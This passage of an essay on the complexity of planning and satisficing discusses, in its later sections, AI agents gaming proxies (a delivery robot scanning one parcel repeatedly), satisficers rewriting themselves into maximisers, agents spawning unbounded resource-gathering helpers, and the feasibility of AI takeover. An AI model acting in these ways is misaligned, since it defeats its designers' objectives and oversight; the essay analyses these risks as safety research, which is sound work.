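Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The condition means that beliefs that differ a lot must lead to noticeably different observations. For example, a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise gives $\gamma=1/2$, even though the robot never learns which readings are random. The condition does not restrict what actions do.

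The delivery robot does not meet this condition. Two mornings that differ only in a distant corridor look identical from the parcel room, so $\gamma=0$. The condition could be met if a screen at every junction showed a map of the whole building, even an unreliable one.

In an observable environment, old observations soon stop mattering. Suppose two robots take the same actions and receive the same readings, but one remembers the whole morning while the other has just lost its memory and thinks every state equally likely. Moving cannot widen the gap between their beliefs, because the same transition probabilities apply to both. New readings narrow the gap on average, though a misleading one may widen it for a while. Golowich and colleagues measured the gap with a standard tool, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and showed that each reading reduces it in expectation by at least $\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\|b-b'\|_1^2$,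 where $b$ and $b'$ are the two beliefs. That reduction becomes very small once the beliefs are close, so they used a second measure to prove that the difference shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as $(1-c\gamma^4)^t$ after $t$ steps, for a constant $c$.

A robot can therefore do nearly as well as possible by remembering only its last $L$ actions and observations. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations there are $(OA)^L$ such records, and backward induction can find a good action for each. The necessary $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of states $S$, the horizon $H$ and the inverse of the permitted error $\varepsilon$. The running time is

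$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasipolynomial. For $n=1000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

That is an enormous improvement in theory, but nobody could run the algorithm with the window that the proof requires. The constant $c$ in the proof is $2^{-40}$. Even with the half-reliable sensor, the bound on the difference between the two beliefs halves only once every 12 trillion observations. The real difference probably shrinks far faster, but the theorem does not prove it.

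A slightly weaker condition, which requires different observations from any two states but not from any two beliefs, is not enough. Golowich and colleagues used a logical formula to build an environment that meets this condition, with two versions of each clause. The two versions produce readings from opposite halves of a list. An agent that thinks both versions equally likely expects readings from the whole list, whichever clause it faces, so it learns nothing about the clause, like the robot that cannot tell which corridor it is in.

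### Newer results for POMDPs

In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) found a broader condition that also permits quasipolynomial planning. The condition is that some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. For the half-reliable sensor, believing the reading is such a rule, with $\rho$ at least 1/2. After 20 readings, the chance that every guess was wrong is less than one in a million.

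The planner cannot determine which guesses were right, so it keeps a list of probabilities that the last correct guess came at the current step, one step ago, two steps ago and so on. For each possibility, it can compute the current belief from the actions and observations since then. A short record of recent actions and observations and a short list of probabilities are enough to plan with, even in environments where old observations still matter.

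Designers can also compute the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. Every $\gamma$-observable environment has a $\rho$ of at least $\gamma^2/9$, so any environment that meets the old condition also meets the new one.

This result is of little use for the delivery robot. When the robot stands at one of its 20 corridors, the other 19 can be in any of 524,288 patterns. No rule can guess all 19 correctly with a probability above 1/524,288, and the exponent in the running time is proportional to $1/\rho$.

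*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a class of problems that does include the robot's. In this class, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The robot's problem qualifies if the robot always knows its own position and nobody moves the carts during the day. Suppose the robot can recharge, and its designers want the highest possible chance that it eventually delivers everything. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3. For this class, the paper gives an algorithm that approximates the best chance as closely as the designers like. This shows that the problem is solvable in principle, which is a much weaker property than being tractable.

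A problem with special structure may still be provably intractable. In a "revealing" POMDP, the agent is certain to learn the full state eventually. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXP-complete in this class. No algorithm can do this for every POMDP, so the structure helps, but the worst cases still take exponential time.

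### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Golowich and colleagues also argued that nobody could improve much on their algorithm. They showed how to turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into an observable POMDP whose size $K$ is exponential in $\sqrt n$. The agent faces a random clause and sets the variables in blocks, while a sensor occasionally reveals which clause it is. In some rare rounds the sensor reveals nothing, so the agent must set the variables without knowing the clause. There are enough rounds that an agent facing an unsatisfiable formula will probably fail at least one. A planner much faster than $K^{\log K}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which the exponential time hypothesis rules out.

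Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently of OpenAI, also in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an 18-page elementary proof.

The lower bound for observable POMDPs has therefore lost its support, but it may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about all such consequences of the hypothesis. The refutation does not provide a faster planner either, because the translation turns formulas into planning problems and not the reverse. A polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT in $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ time. The new algorithms are much slower than that, since the exponent in OpenAI's bound is only slightly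 smaller than $n$. Anyone who doubts that 3-SAT can be solved that fast therefore still has a reason, though a weaker one, to expect observable POMDPs to be intractable. The PSPACE-hardness and undecidability results for general POMDPs are unaffected.

The new algorithm won't help real planners. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm just tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. Practical programs use conflict-driven clause learning, which records a new clause at each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Computational Complexity* that the new algorithm will never beat this method.

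### Changing the environment

Designers who cannot solve a planning problem can often replace it with an easier one, for example by installing cameras in the corridors for the delivery robot. Golowich and colleagues defend their condition partly by arguing that people can often install better sensors even when they cannot change how a system behaves. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may drive less skilfully than people but can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

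Codebreakers do something similar. As Gwern recounts, documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency could often avoid the hard mathematics, for example by planting bugs in computers it intercepted in the post or by stealing private keys.

An AI system may have such options too, and a theorem about the building as it stands does not limit an agent that can rearrange it. Rearranging the building might also be far from what the designers consider ordinary behaviour.

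### The argument that complexity caps AI

Some writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from complexity theory. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Naam argues that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows much faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Myhrvold argues that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them will never lack work.

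Gwern reconstructs the general argument in eight steps:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
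6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. The total long-term consequences of AI will therefore be small.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks that each of the first five premises is questionable or false.

Gwern responds to step 1 by pointing out that the theorems concern exact, general solutions in the worst case, and by listing many of the ways round them described above. This reply is good for tasks with the kind of structure that satellite schedules and road maps have. It is weaker for tasks that nobody has yet solved at scale, because success on one family of NP-hard problems is little evidence about another. The list also includes the possibility that P = NP, which few theorists expect. Gwern doesn't address step 2 separately, but the formula with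 20 million variables also counts against it.

The reply to step 3 is that complexity classes ignore speed and hardware, and a brain and a data centre may differ enormously in both. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

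Aaronson's remark seems decisive against any argument that hardness protects people from machines. But Gwern also claims that faster hardware and better code could let an agent solve instances several times larger, and this depends on the algorithm. If the number of steps grows as $n^2$, a million times more computing power allows instances 1,000 times larger. If the agent must search all $2^n$ possibilities, the same increase adds only about 20 variables. Step 3 is right about problems that require this exhaustive search.

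On step 4, Gwern observes that a small advantage may bring a large reward, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second or a shipping company cuts its costs by 1%. These are mostly competitions, where being slightly better than a rival is enough to win. Outside competition, a slightly better weather forecast may be only slightly more valuable. The essay also points out that humans have remade the planet with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, even though each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before. The example is striking, but it is only one case, and humans also owe much of their power to language and accumulated knowledge.

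Naam's calculation about successors also applies to step 4. Gwern replies that an AI could easily produce a successor exactly as intelligent as itself by making a copy. This exposes a flaw in the calculation but does not answer the worry that each improvement may be harder than the last. Gwern's answer to that worry is that the AI could acquire more computing power, whereas Naam assumes a fixed amount. How quickly it could do so depends on economic and physical facts outside complexity theory.

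Gwern disputes step 5, arguing that small advantages accumulate. Based on their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. At that rate, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This calculation treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game, although top players often draw. It also assumes that the advantage lasts, but in business or war a rival may copy it.

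Steps 6 and 8 are conclusions and need no separate reply. Step 7 does not account for how easily people can copy software. Gwern suggests that billions of AI systems, each no more intelligent than a person, would transform society even if none of them solved larger problem instances than a person can. This argument depends on human-level AI, which most people who worry about what such systems might do also assume.

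Gwern says that any one of these objections destroys the argument. An objection that proves a premise false would do so, but several of them only make a premise doubtful. The essay ends with the more modest conclusion that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI can do. Both the argument and the objections concern capability, so someone can accept every objection and still expect limited planners to stay close to ordinary behaviour.

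### How well current systems plan

Large language models have no built-in planning algorithm with guarantees, so their planning ability has to be tested by experiment. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave three models formal descriptions of planning problems from a competition and asked them for complete plans. The best model, GPT-5, solved about as many problems as LAMA, an established planning program. All three did worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the descriptions with arbitrary ones.

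Renaming does not change an instance's complexity, and a conventional planner ignores what the names mean. The drop in performance after renaming therefore suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns as well as on search. A planner that relies on such patterns may do very well on problems that resemble its training data and worse on equally difficult ones that do not. The problems required only a working plan, so the results provide little evidence of how close the models came to optimal plans. The models tested are now more than a year old.

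More recent evidence comes from mathematics, the field that Myhrvold thought would remain out of reach. Finding a formal proof of limited length is an NP problem, because a computer can quickly check a proposed proof. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In 2022 Fortnow thought that AI was still far from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He now writes in Computational Complexity that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

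OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was set, but it still settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. It did so without any progress on P versus NP.

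## Whether real agents must settle for good enough

The usual view is that if no machine can reliably find the best plan, real agents must satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies this to current AI agents, arguing that an agent generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures, so it must produce a course of action that seems adequate given its knowledge and resources.

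This inference is weaker than it looks, partly because people use "satisficing" to mean several things: a rule for when to stop searching, a cap on the score, a search that takes into account the computation it uses, or the best that a given machine can do. An agent that satisfices in one of these senses may stop long before one that satisfices in another.

### A rule for stopping

The "economic man" of textbooks knows all the options and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace him with a decision-maker of limited knowledge and computing power. In one example, a person selling a house regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this "aspiration level", without needing to know what later buyers would have paid.

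Chess players also settle for good enough. A player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without wondering whether another move also wins. In a typical middle game, eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ sequences. When Simon looked only for a clearly winning line in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, so a search that keeps failing will eventually find something acceptable.

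Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists satisficing among several procedures that make intractable decisions tractable. Another is to replace a broad goal with subgoals that people can observe and measure. Simon had seen the trouble with broad goals in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the heads of two city agencies that jointly ran the playgrounds agreed on the programme's aims but kept arguing over money. One saw playgrounds as green space and the other as places for supervised play, and neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve. Measurable subgoals are proxies, so the limits that make an agent stop searching early also give it a reason to rely on proxies.

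### A cap on the score

Designers might instead cap an agent's score so that it settles for good enough. Suppose the delivery robot gets no credit for more than 12 scans a day. It then has no reason to make a thirteenth, but it is still a maximiser. If its present policy has a 99% chance of reaching 12 scans, it will choose one with a 99.9% chance over it, and it may spend the rest of its battery checking the scan log. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, describes a similar agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), which has the goal of obtaining a fixed number of paperclips and counts the ones it has over and over.

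Capping the score doesn't make planning easier either. In the building that theorists construct from a logical formula, every score is already 0 or 1. The cap therefore changes nothing, and finding the best policy is still NP-hard.

Armstrong's own satisficer works differently. It is content once its expected utility, meaning its average score over the possible outcomes, reaches a certain level. With a level of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. A commenter on the post pointed out how much this differs from a cap:

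$$\min(\mathbb{E}[U],\,9)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\mathbb{E}[\min(U,\,9)]$$

A gamble with one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected yield of ten paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent with a capped score would value the gamble at almost nothing and would rather make nine paperclips.

### Counting the cost of search

Tucker (2017) contrasts two people who sometimes pass over a better option. Suzy does not care about getting as much as she can, and the good-enough option gives her what she really wants. Mary does care but has a reason to take less. For example, searching further might take more time and effort than the likely gain is worth. Mary is still maximising if we count that time and effort.

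Many economists prefer to describe limited agents in this way. In 1961, for example, George Stigler argued that people shopping for a used car should keep looking until the expected saving from one more visit no longer covers its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that, on this view, limited agents are still maximisers.

Simon had already worked out such a rule for the house seller in an appendix to the 1955 paper. The best acceptance price equals the average price the seller would get by refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on.

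A simpler version shows how this price depends on the cost of searching. Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each is independent of the others, and that seeing one costs $c$. Let $r$ be the lowest offer the seller will accept. A further offer beats $r$ with probability $1-r$, and when it does, it beats it by $(1-r)/2$ on average. At the best level, the expected gain from one more look just equals its cost:

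$$\frac{(1-r)^2}{2}=c\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1-\sqrt{2c}$$

| Cost per look | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

A rational satisficer therefore becomes more demanding as the cost of search falls. In this example its acceptance level can't rise much, because no offer can exceed 1. Suppose instead that offers have no upper limit, and the chance of an offer above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. The best acceptance level is then $1/c$, so when the cost falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the level rises from 50 to 5,000. The effect of a lower search cost therefore depends heavily on the distribution of offers.

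Simon doubted that people could follow such a rule, because the seller would need almost complete information about the chances of all later offers. A real seller would start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust. But Simon conceded in his Nobel lecture that in the long run such adjustments might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included. So even the plain stopping rule may become more demanding as computing gets cheaper.

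It is also hard to account for the effort of thinking. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount, but thinking takes effort, so a fuller description of the problem includes choosing how to think about it. That choice takes effort too, which adds a further choice, and so on without end, and each version of the problem is harder than the one before.

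In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage worried that, under the standard theory, a person who bets on a remote digit of $\pi$ ought to compute that digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He suspected that any theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Some theorists reply that the sequence of problems converges to a limit, and that the rational agent does whatever is best at that limit. Others prove that further deliberation past a certain level always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that these infinite constructions look less and less like the problems limited agents face. Real agents do act, but at some point they must follow a rule without first calculating whether it is worth following.

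### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by asking which program the designer should install. They start from perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant and allows no time to work it out. AI researchers had mostly settled for programs that eventually find what would have been the best action, but a chess program of this kind might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Choosing the best computation for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice is often harder than the decision itself.

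Let $L$ be the set of programs that a given machine can run, and let $V(p)$ be the average score of program $p$ on that machine in the environments it will face, including any losses from slow thinking. A program $p^*$ is bounded-optimal if no other program for the machine scores higher:

$$V(p^*)\ \ge\ V(p)\quad\text{for every program } p \text{ in } L$$

Some program always meets this standard, because the machine can hold only finitely many different programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, though none plays perfectly.

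Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively. If the agent must act after exactly 8 seconds, the best program runs only the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running the 7-second procedure alone earns 0.21 on average, because the deadline often comes before it finishes. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns 0.25. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best answer it has, without ever checking whether that answer is good enough.

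An aspiration level can still be useful in a bounded-optimal design. Russell and Subramanian describe an all-purpose program that runs, one after another, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time. On a machine faster by a constant factor, it does as well as a program built for the particular deadline. When there is no deadline but delay reduces the value of the result, the program needs a rule for when to stop, and they prove that a suitable aspiration level is enough. The program is then a satisficer with a very high threshold, the quality that a specialised program would have reached by the time it acted.

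To build a bounded-optimal agent, a designer has to do a hard search through possible programs. Russell and Subramanian succeeded only for very simple agents, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve in general. Real AI systems are probably not bounded-optimal. Still, the definition shows that an agent with limited resources can aim for the highest score it can get.

### From hard problems to satisficing

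Computational hardness does not force agents to satisfice, meaning to accept the first plan that reaches some set level. Since no fast algorithm finds the best plan on every instance, it is reasonable to expect that agents facing hard instances will often miss it. But such an agent can still keep improving its plan until time runs out, or generate a thousand plans and use the one that scores highest.

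A limited agent can also find the exact optimum of a simplified model. Simon helped design a rule this way for factories that had to plan production without knowing future orders. The designers assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute. Simon counted this as satisficing, because the best solution for the simplified world was at most satisfactory in the real one. But the agent is still maximising within its model, and may choose an extreme solution if the model leaves out something important.

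Satisficing does not by itself make a problem tractable either. The hardness theorems are about deciding whether any policy scores at least $k$, and a satisficer with level $k$ has to decide the same thing. If a fast program could satisfice at any level, either producing a good enough plan or correctly reporting that none exists, designers could use it to optimise. If the robot's best possible average is somewhere between 0 and 16 parcels, they would first ask for a plan that averages at least 8, then 12 if that succeeded or 4 if it failed, and keep halving the range. Ten requests would bring them within 1/64 of a parcel of the best possible average.

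The difficulty of satisficing therefore depends on the level required. In the building with one corridor for each clause of a formula, the robot has three chances to get onto the safe track. If every clause involves three different variables, a robot that presses buttons at random misses all three chances one time in eight, so it escapes 87.5% of the time. Satisficing at that level is easy, but Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is hard at any fixed level above it. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a list of presses that works, for example, 88% of the time, even in buildings where some list works every time.

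For other problems, even a rough approximation is hard to find. When many copies of this building are joined end to end, guaranteeing even a thousandth of the best score is NP-hard.

Satisficing saves the effort of showing that nothing better exists. Simon compared it to checking whether any plan satisfies a list of constraints, a standard task in linear programming, which is a method for allocating resources. A required pay-off is one more constraint. The saving is large when acceptable plans are common. If one plan in a thousand is good enough, even random guessing will find one after about a thousand tries. But if the required pay-off is close to the highest possible, checking whether any plan meets the constraints can be as hard as optimising.

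A satisficer can always finish in reasonable time by lowering its aspirations, as Simon's does. But "good enough" may then mean only what its search could reach, and a stronger search would reach more. The theorems show that no fast planner can guarantee a demanding level on every instance, but they don't limit how well a planner may do on a particular one.

### Whether approximation restores tractability

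Cognitive scientists have had much the same argument about the human mind. Many of their models treat thinking as Bayesian inference, in which a person updates probabilities as evidence comes in. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general, so defenders of the models often reply that the brain only approximates it, for example by sampling a few possibilities or settling for satisfactory answers.

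Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reject this reply as a general solution. They argue that most forms of approximate Bayesian inference are as intractable as exact inference unless the inputs are restricted. Defenders of the reply therefore have to explain what makes the approximation feasible.

Kwisthout gives an example of such an explanation. Suppose a doctor wants the most likely explanation of a patient's symptoms, and most other facts about the patient hardly matter. An exact calculation averages over every combination of those facts. A cheaper method picks values for them at random, sometimes only once. This method is also intractable in general, but under certain plausible conditions it has a fast approximation, and the resulting explanation is typically almost as good as the exact one. Van Rooij, Kwisthout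 and colleagues describe how theories on which people behave "as if" they were rational could also meet the requirement of tractability.

This weakens the case for expecting limited agents to make modest plans. If lowering the standard is not enough to make a problem feasible to solve, an agent that regularly succeeds must be exploiting some structure in the problems it meets. That structure may also let it far exceed the standard its designers considered good enough.

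The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a different defence of human rationality, which they call resource rationality. They suggest that people tend to use the mental procedure that best balances good decisions against the time and effort of thinking, among the procedures a brain can run. This is bounded optimality applied to people. It does not imply that their answers will be close to ideal, because a resource-rational person still does badly on a problem if every feasible procedure does. The theorems about approximation therefore do not refute it.

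Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, calls the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" and treats the appeal to limited resources as a retreat. It is a retreat, but the position is still fairly strong. Its main weakness is that finding the best procedure for an agent with limited resources may itself be intractable, so evolution and learning may have settled on a much worse one.

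### Satisficers that become maximisers

Suppose that designers deliberately build a satisficer, hoping that it will stop before it does anything extreme. Armstrong argued in 2011 that it might not stay a satisficer. Let $U$ be the agent's utility. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{some agent maximises }U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{some agent satisfices }U]$$

because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. Now imagine a satisficer that can rewrite its own code and has found a complicated strategy that reaches its level. If it turned itself into a maximiser, the maximiser could carry out the same strategy and would depart from it only for something better. Rewriting itself would therefore also reach the level, and it might be easier. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers to be about as dangerous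 as maximisers unless very careful rules prevent this.

The commenter BruceyB gave a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a level of nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. Sally knows she will accept the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected prize is therefore 8.5, which is below her level. If she turned herself into a maximiser before the show, she would refuse the nine and get ten, and her expected prize would be nine.

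Other commenters objected that if Sally could choose a plan for the whole show in advance, she could decide to refuse the nine without rewriting herself. But she would then act just as a maximiser does. Another objection was that a satisficer already above its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

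The longest exchange was over the definition of a satisficer. One commenter argued that being satisfied should be part of the utility function, so an agent with a capped score would gain nothing by becoming an uncapped maximiser. Armstrong replied that the disagreement was largely about words, since one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and the kind with a capped score already is one.

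The argument shows that a satisficer may find it acceptable to become a maximiser, and that in some situations this is the only acceptable option, but it does not show how often that would happen. It also relies on an ideal maximiser, which finds the best action without using any time or computation. A limited planner cannot become an ideal maximiser, only an agent that keeps searching for improvements and may miss deadlines that a satisficer would have met.

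A related worry in the comments applies even without ideal maximisers. The easiest way for an agent to reach a modest goal may be to build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper may carry on after the agent is satisfied. Another commenter suggested, more hopefully, that a satisficer might avoid seizing power because that would provoke resistance, and modest demands are more likely to succeed.

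### Which acceptable plan the agent picks

Armstrong came to think it was a worse problem that nobody had specified what satisficers would do. In an example from 2015, a satisficer can meet its goal by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could also release a second agent that turns the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Both plans meet the goal, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't favour the harmless one.

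Simon had noticed a milder form of this in 1955. If several moves lead to checkmate, we cannot predict which one a player will choose, because we have no theory of the order in which players examine moves.

Thorstad's example of booking a hotel room for a conference shows how much a satisficer can ignore. The traveller wants a room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast, and takes the first one that qualifies. A price of $149 is as good as $1. An excellent room for $100 fails if it is six miles away. Anything missing from the list, such as a rewards programme, has no influence. This is often a sensible way for a traveller to save effort, but if a powerful AI system chose this way, the things missing from its list might include serious harm to other people.

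Likewise, if the delivery robot only has to reach 12 scans a day, it can deliver 12 parcels or stand at the nearest door and scan one parcel 12 times. Its choice depends on whether it finds the couriers' usual routes or the scanning trick first. Designers who want ordinary behaviour therefore have to control where the search begins or how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. Agents called quantilizers do the latter by choosing at random among the better-scoring ordinary plans.

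In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong tried adding an upper limit. A "doubly bounded" satisficer aims for an expected utility between $q$ and $r$. It will not generally turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed $r$.

In Armstrong's example, an agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it chooses. Picking at random gives 1/2 on average, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. If the agent's average must fall within a very narrow range centred on 2/3, it has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser, but if the range is centred on 1/2, it can pick at random. The agent could also follow an odd rule, such as picking the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and picking at random otherwise. This rule averages 25/48 (the post gives 19/48 because of an arithmetic error), and Armstrong sees no natural utility function that it maximises.

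Armstrong presented the design as a curiosity and claimed only that it does not directly become a maximiser. A later research project, SatisfIA, has developed a similar idea. Its simplest agents, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, try to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target.

A target of exactly 12 scans would stop the delivery robot from scanning one parcel 150 times every day, but would still allow it to scan one parcel 12 times. It would even allow an 8% chance of 150 scans and a 92% chance of doing nothing, since that also averages 12.

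## The argument that limited planners rarely reach extreme solutions

Designers would not need caps or targets if limited planners stayed close to ordinary behaviour anyway. Several writers expect something like this, though each defends only part of the case. The full argument has four premises:

1. Harmful plans are the ones with extreme scores on the proxy.
2. Such plans are rare and costly to find.
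3. A limited planner examines few plans, and it starts from familiar ones.
4. It stops at the first acceptable plan.

A limited planner will therefore usually act within the ordinary range, and it will seldom do serious harm.

The argument can still work without premise 4, because the best of a few familiar plans is probably still an ordinary plan. Without premise 1, it would show only that the planner's scores are modest, which would not be reassuring if harmful plans can also get modest scores.

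### The case for each premise and against it

The strongest argument for premise 1, that harm comes with extreme scores, is that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the cases they know. Among the couriers' usual routes, more scans mean more deliveries, so a robot that keeps to those routes can't do much harm.

But a bad plan can earn an ordinary score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies another student's homework and so gets the right answers without learning the material. The mark is no higher than an honest student's, so a teacher can't use it to detect the copying. Likewise, the score of a robot that scans one parcel 12 times doesn't reveal the cheating. Premise 1 is more plausible for harms of excess, such as an agent using up a company's entire computing budget, than for cheating.

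Extreme plans need many things to go right, which supports premise 2, that such plans are rare and hard to find. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), mention that an AI trying to take over the world might have to found many companies to raise money, run successful political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing. If a scheme has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole scheme works about 11% of the time. AI models' errors are also often inconsistent, which would make a long scheme even harder to carry out.

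However, a rare plan isn't always hard to find. A safe's combination is one number among millions, and a burglar has to try them one by one because a nearly correct number doesn't open the safe. The top of a hill is also one spot among millions, but anyone can find it by walking uphill. Many proxies are like the hill, because a planner can raise its score step by step, as when each extra scan of the same parcel adds to the score. The chains of buildings in the proofs about approximation are more like safes, since a plan that is almost right earns almost nothing. The theorems don't show which kind of problem a real proxy will create, and how far a planner can raise its score depends on how quickly better plans become rarer.

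Premise 3, that limited planners examine only a few familiar plans, fits what we know about people, who seldom weigh more than a handful of options. It also fits language models to some extent, because they learn from human writing and tend to propose what a person might propose.

But the few plans that a limited planner considers need not be random. A chess master considers only a few moves, but years of practice have made them good ones. Similarly, a planner that compares three plans may get them from a neural network that its developers trained over millions of attempts. In that case, most of the search took place during training. If the training rewarded scans, the scanning trick may be the plan the robot is most likely to consider. This objection is serious for systems that learn by trial and error, but weaker for systems that mostly imitate people.

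Premise 4 is the weakest as a general claim, because computational limits don't force an agent to stop at the first acceptable plan. If an agent does stop there, its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with the mildest plan and works towards the most drastic, a faster computer does no harm, because the agent stops at the same plan sooner. A new option might do harm if the agent puts it in the wrong place in the order.

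An AI that looks for a simple plan can still choose a drastic one. In an example from an online discussion, Lawrence asks an AI to get him a cheeseburger with at least 90% probability. The AI's usual plan fails because the local burger restaurant is closed. The next simplest plan is to recruit a few more computers and tell them to make the probability as high as possible, because that instruction is slightly simpler than one that stops at 90%.

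### Whether superior planning pays in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman defend a version of premise 2 for plans that take years and involve many people. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can plan over such periods. But this AI would face people who have powerful AI tools for short tasks whose results others can judge on their merits, such as writing software or designing a bridge. To take control, the AI would need a large advantage in strategy. Barak and Edelman think a superior mind's advantage shrinks the further ahead it plans.

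One of their examples is weather forecasting. Elaborate numerical models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead, and eventually the seasonal average is just as accurate.

Heninger (2023) worked out a simpler case, a pinball that bounces between discs. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so after $n$ bounces an initial uncertainty $\delta_0$ has grown to

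$$\delta_n=5^n\,\delta_0$$

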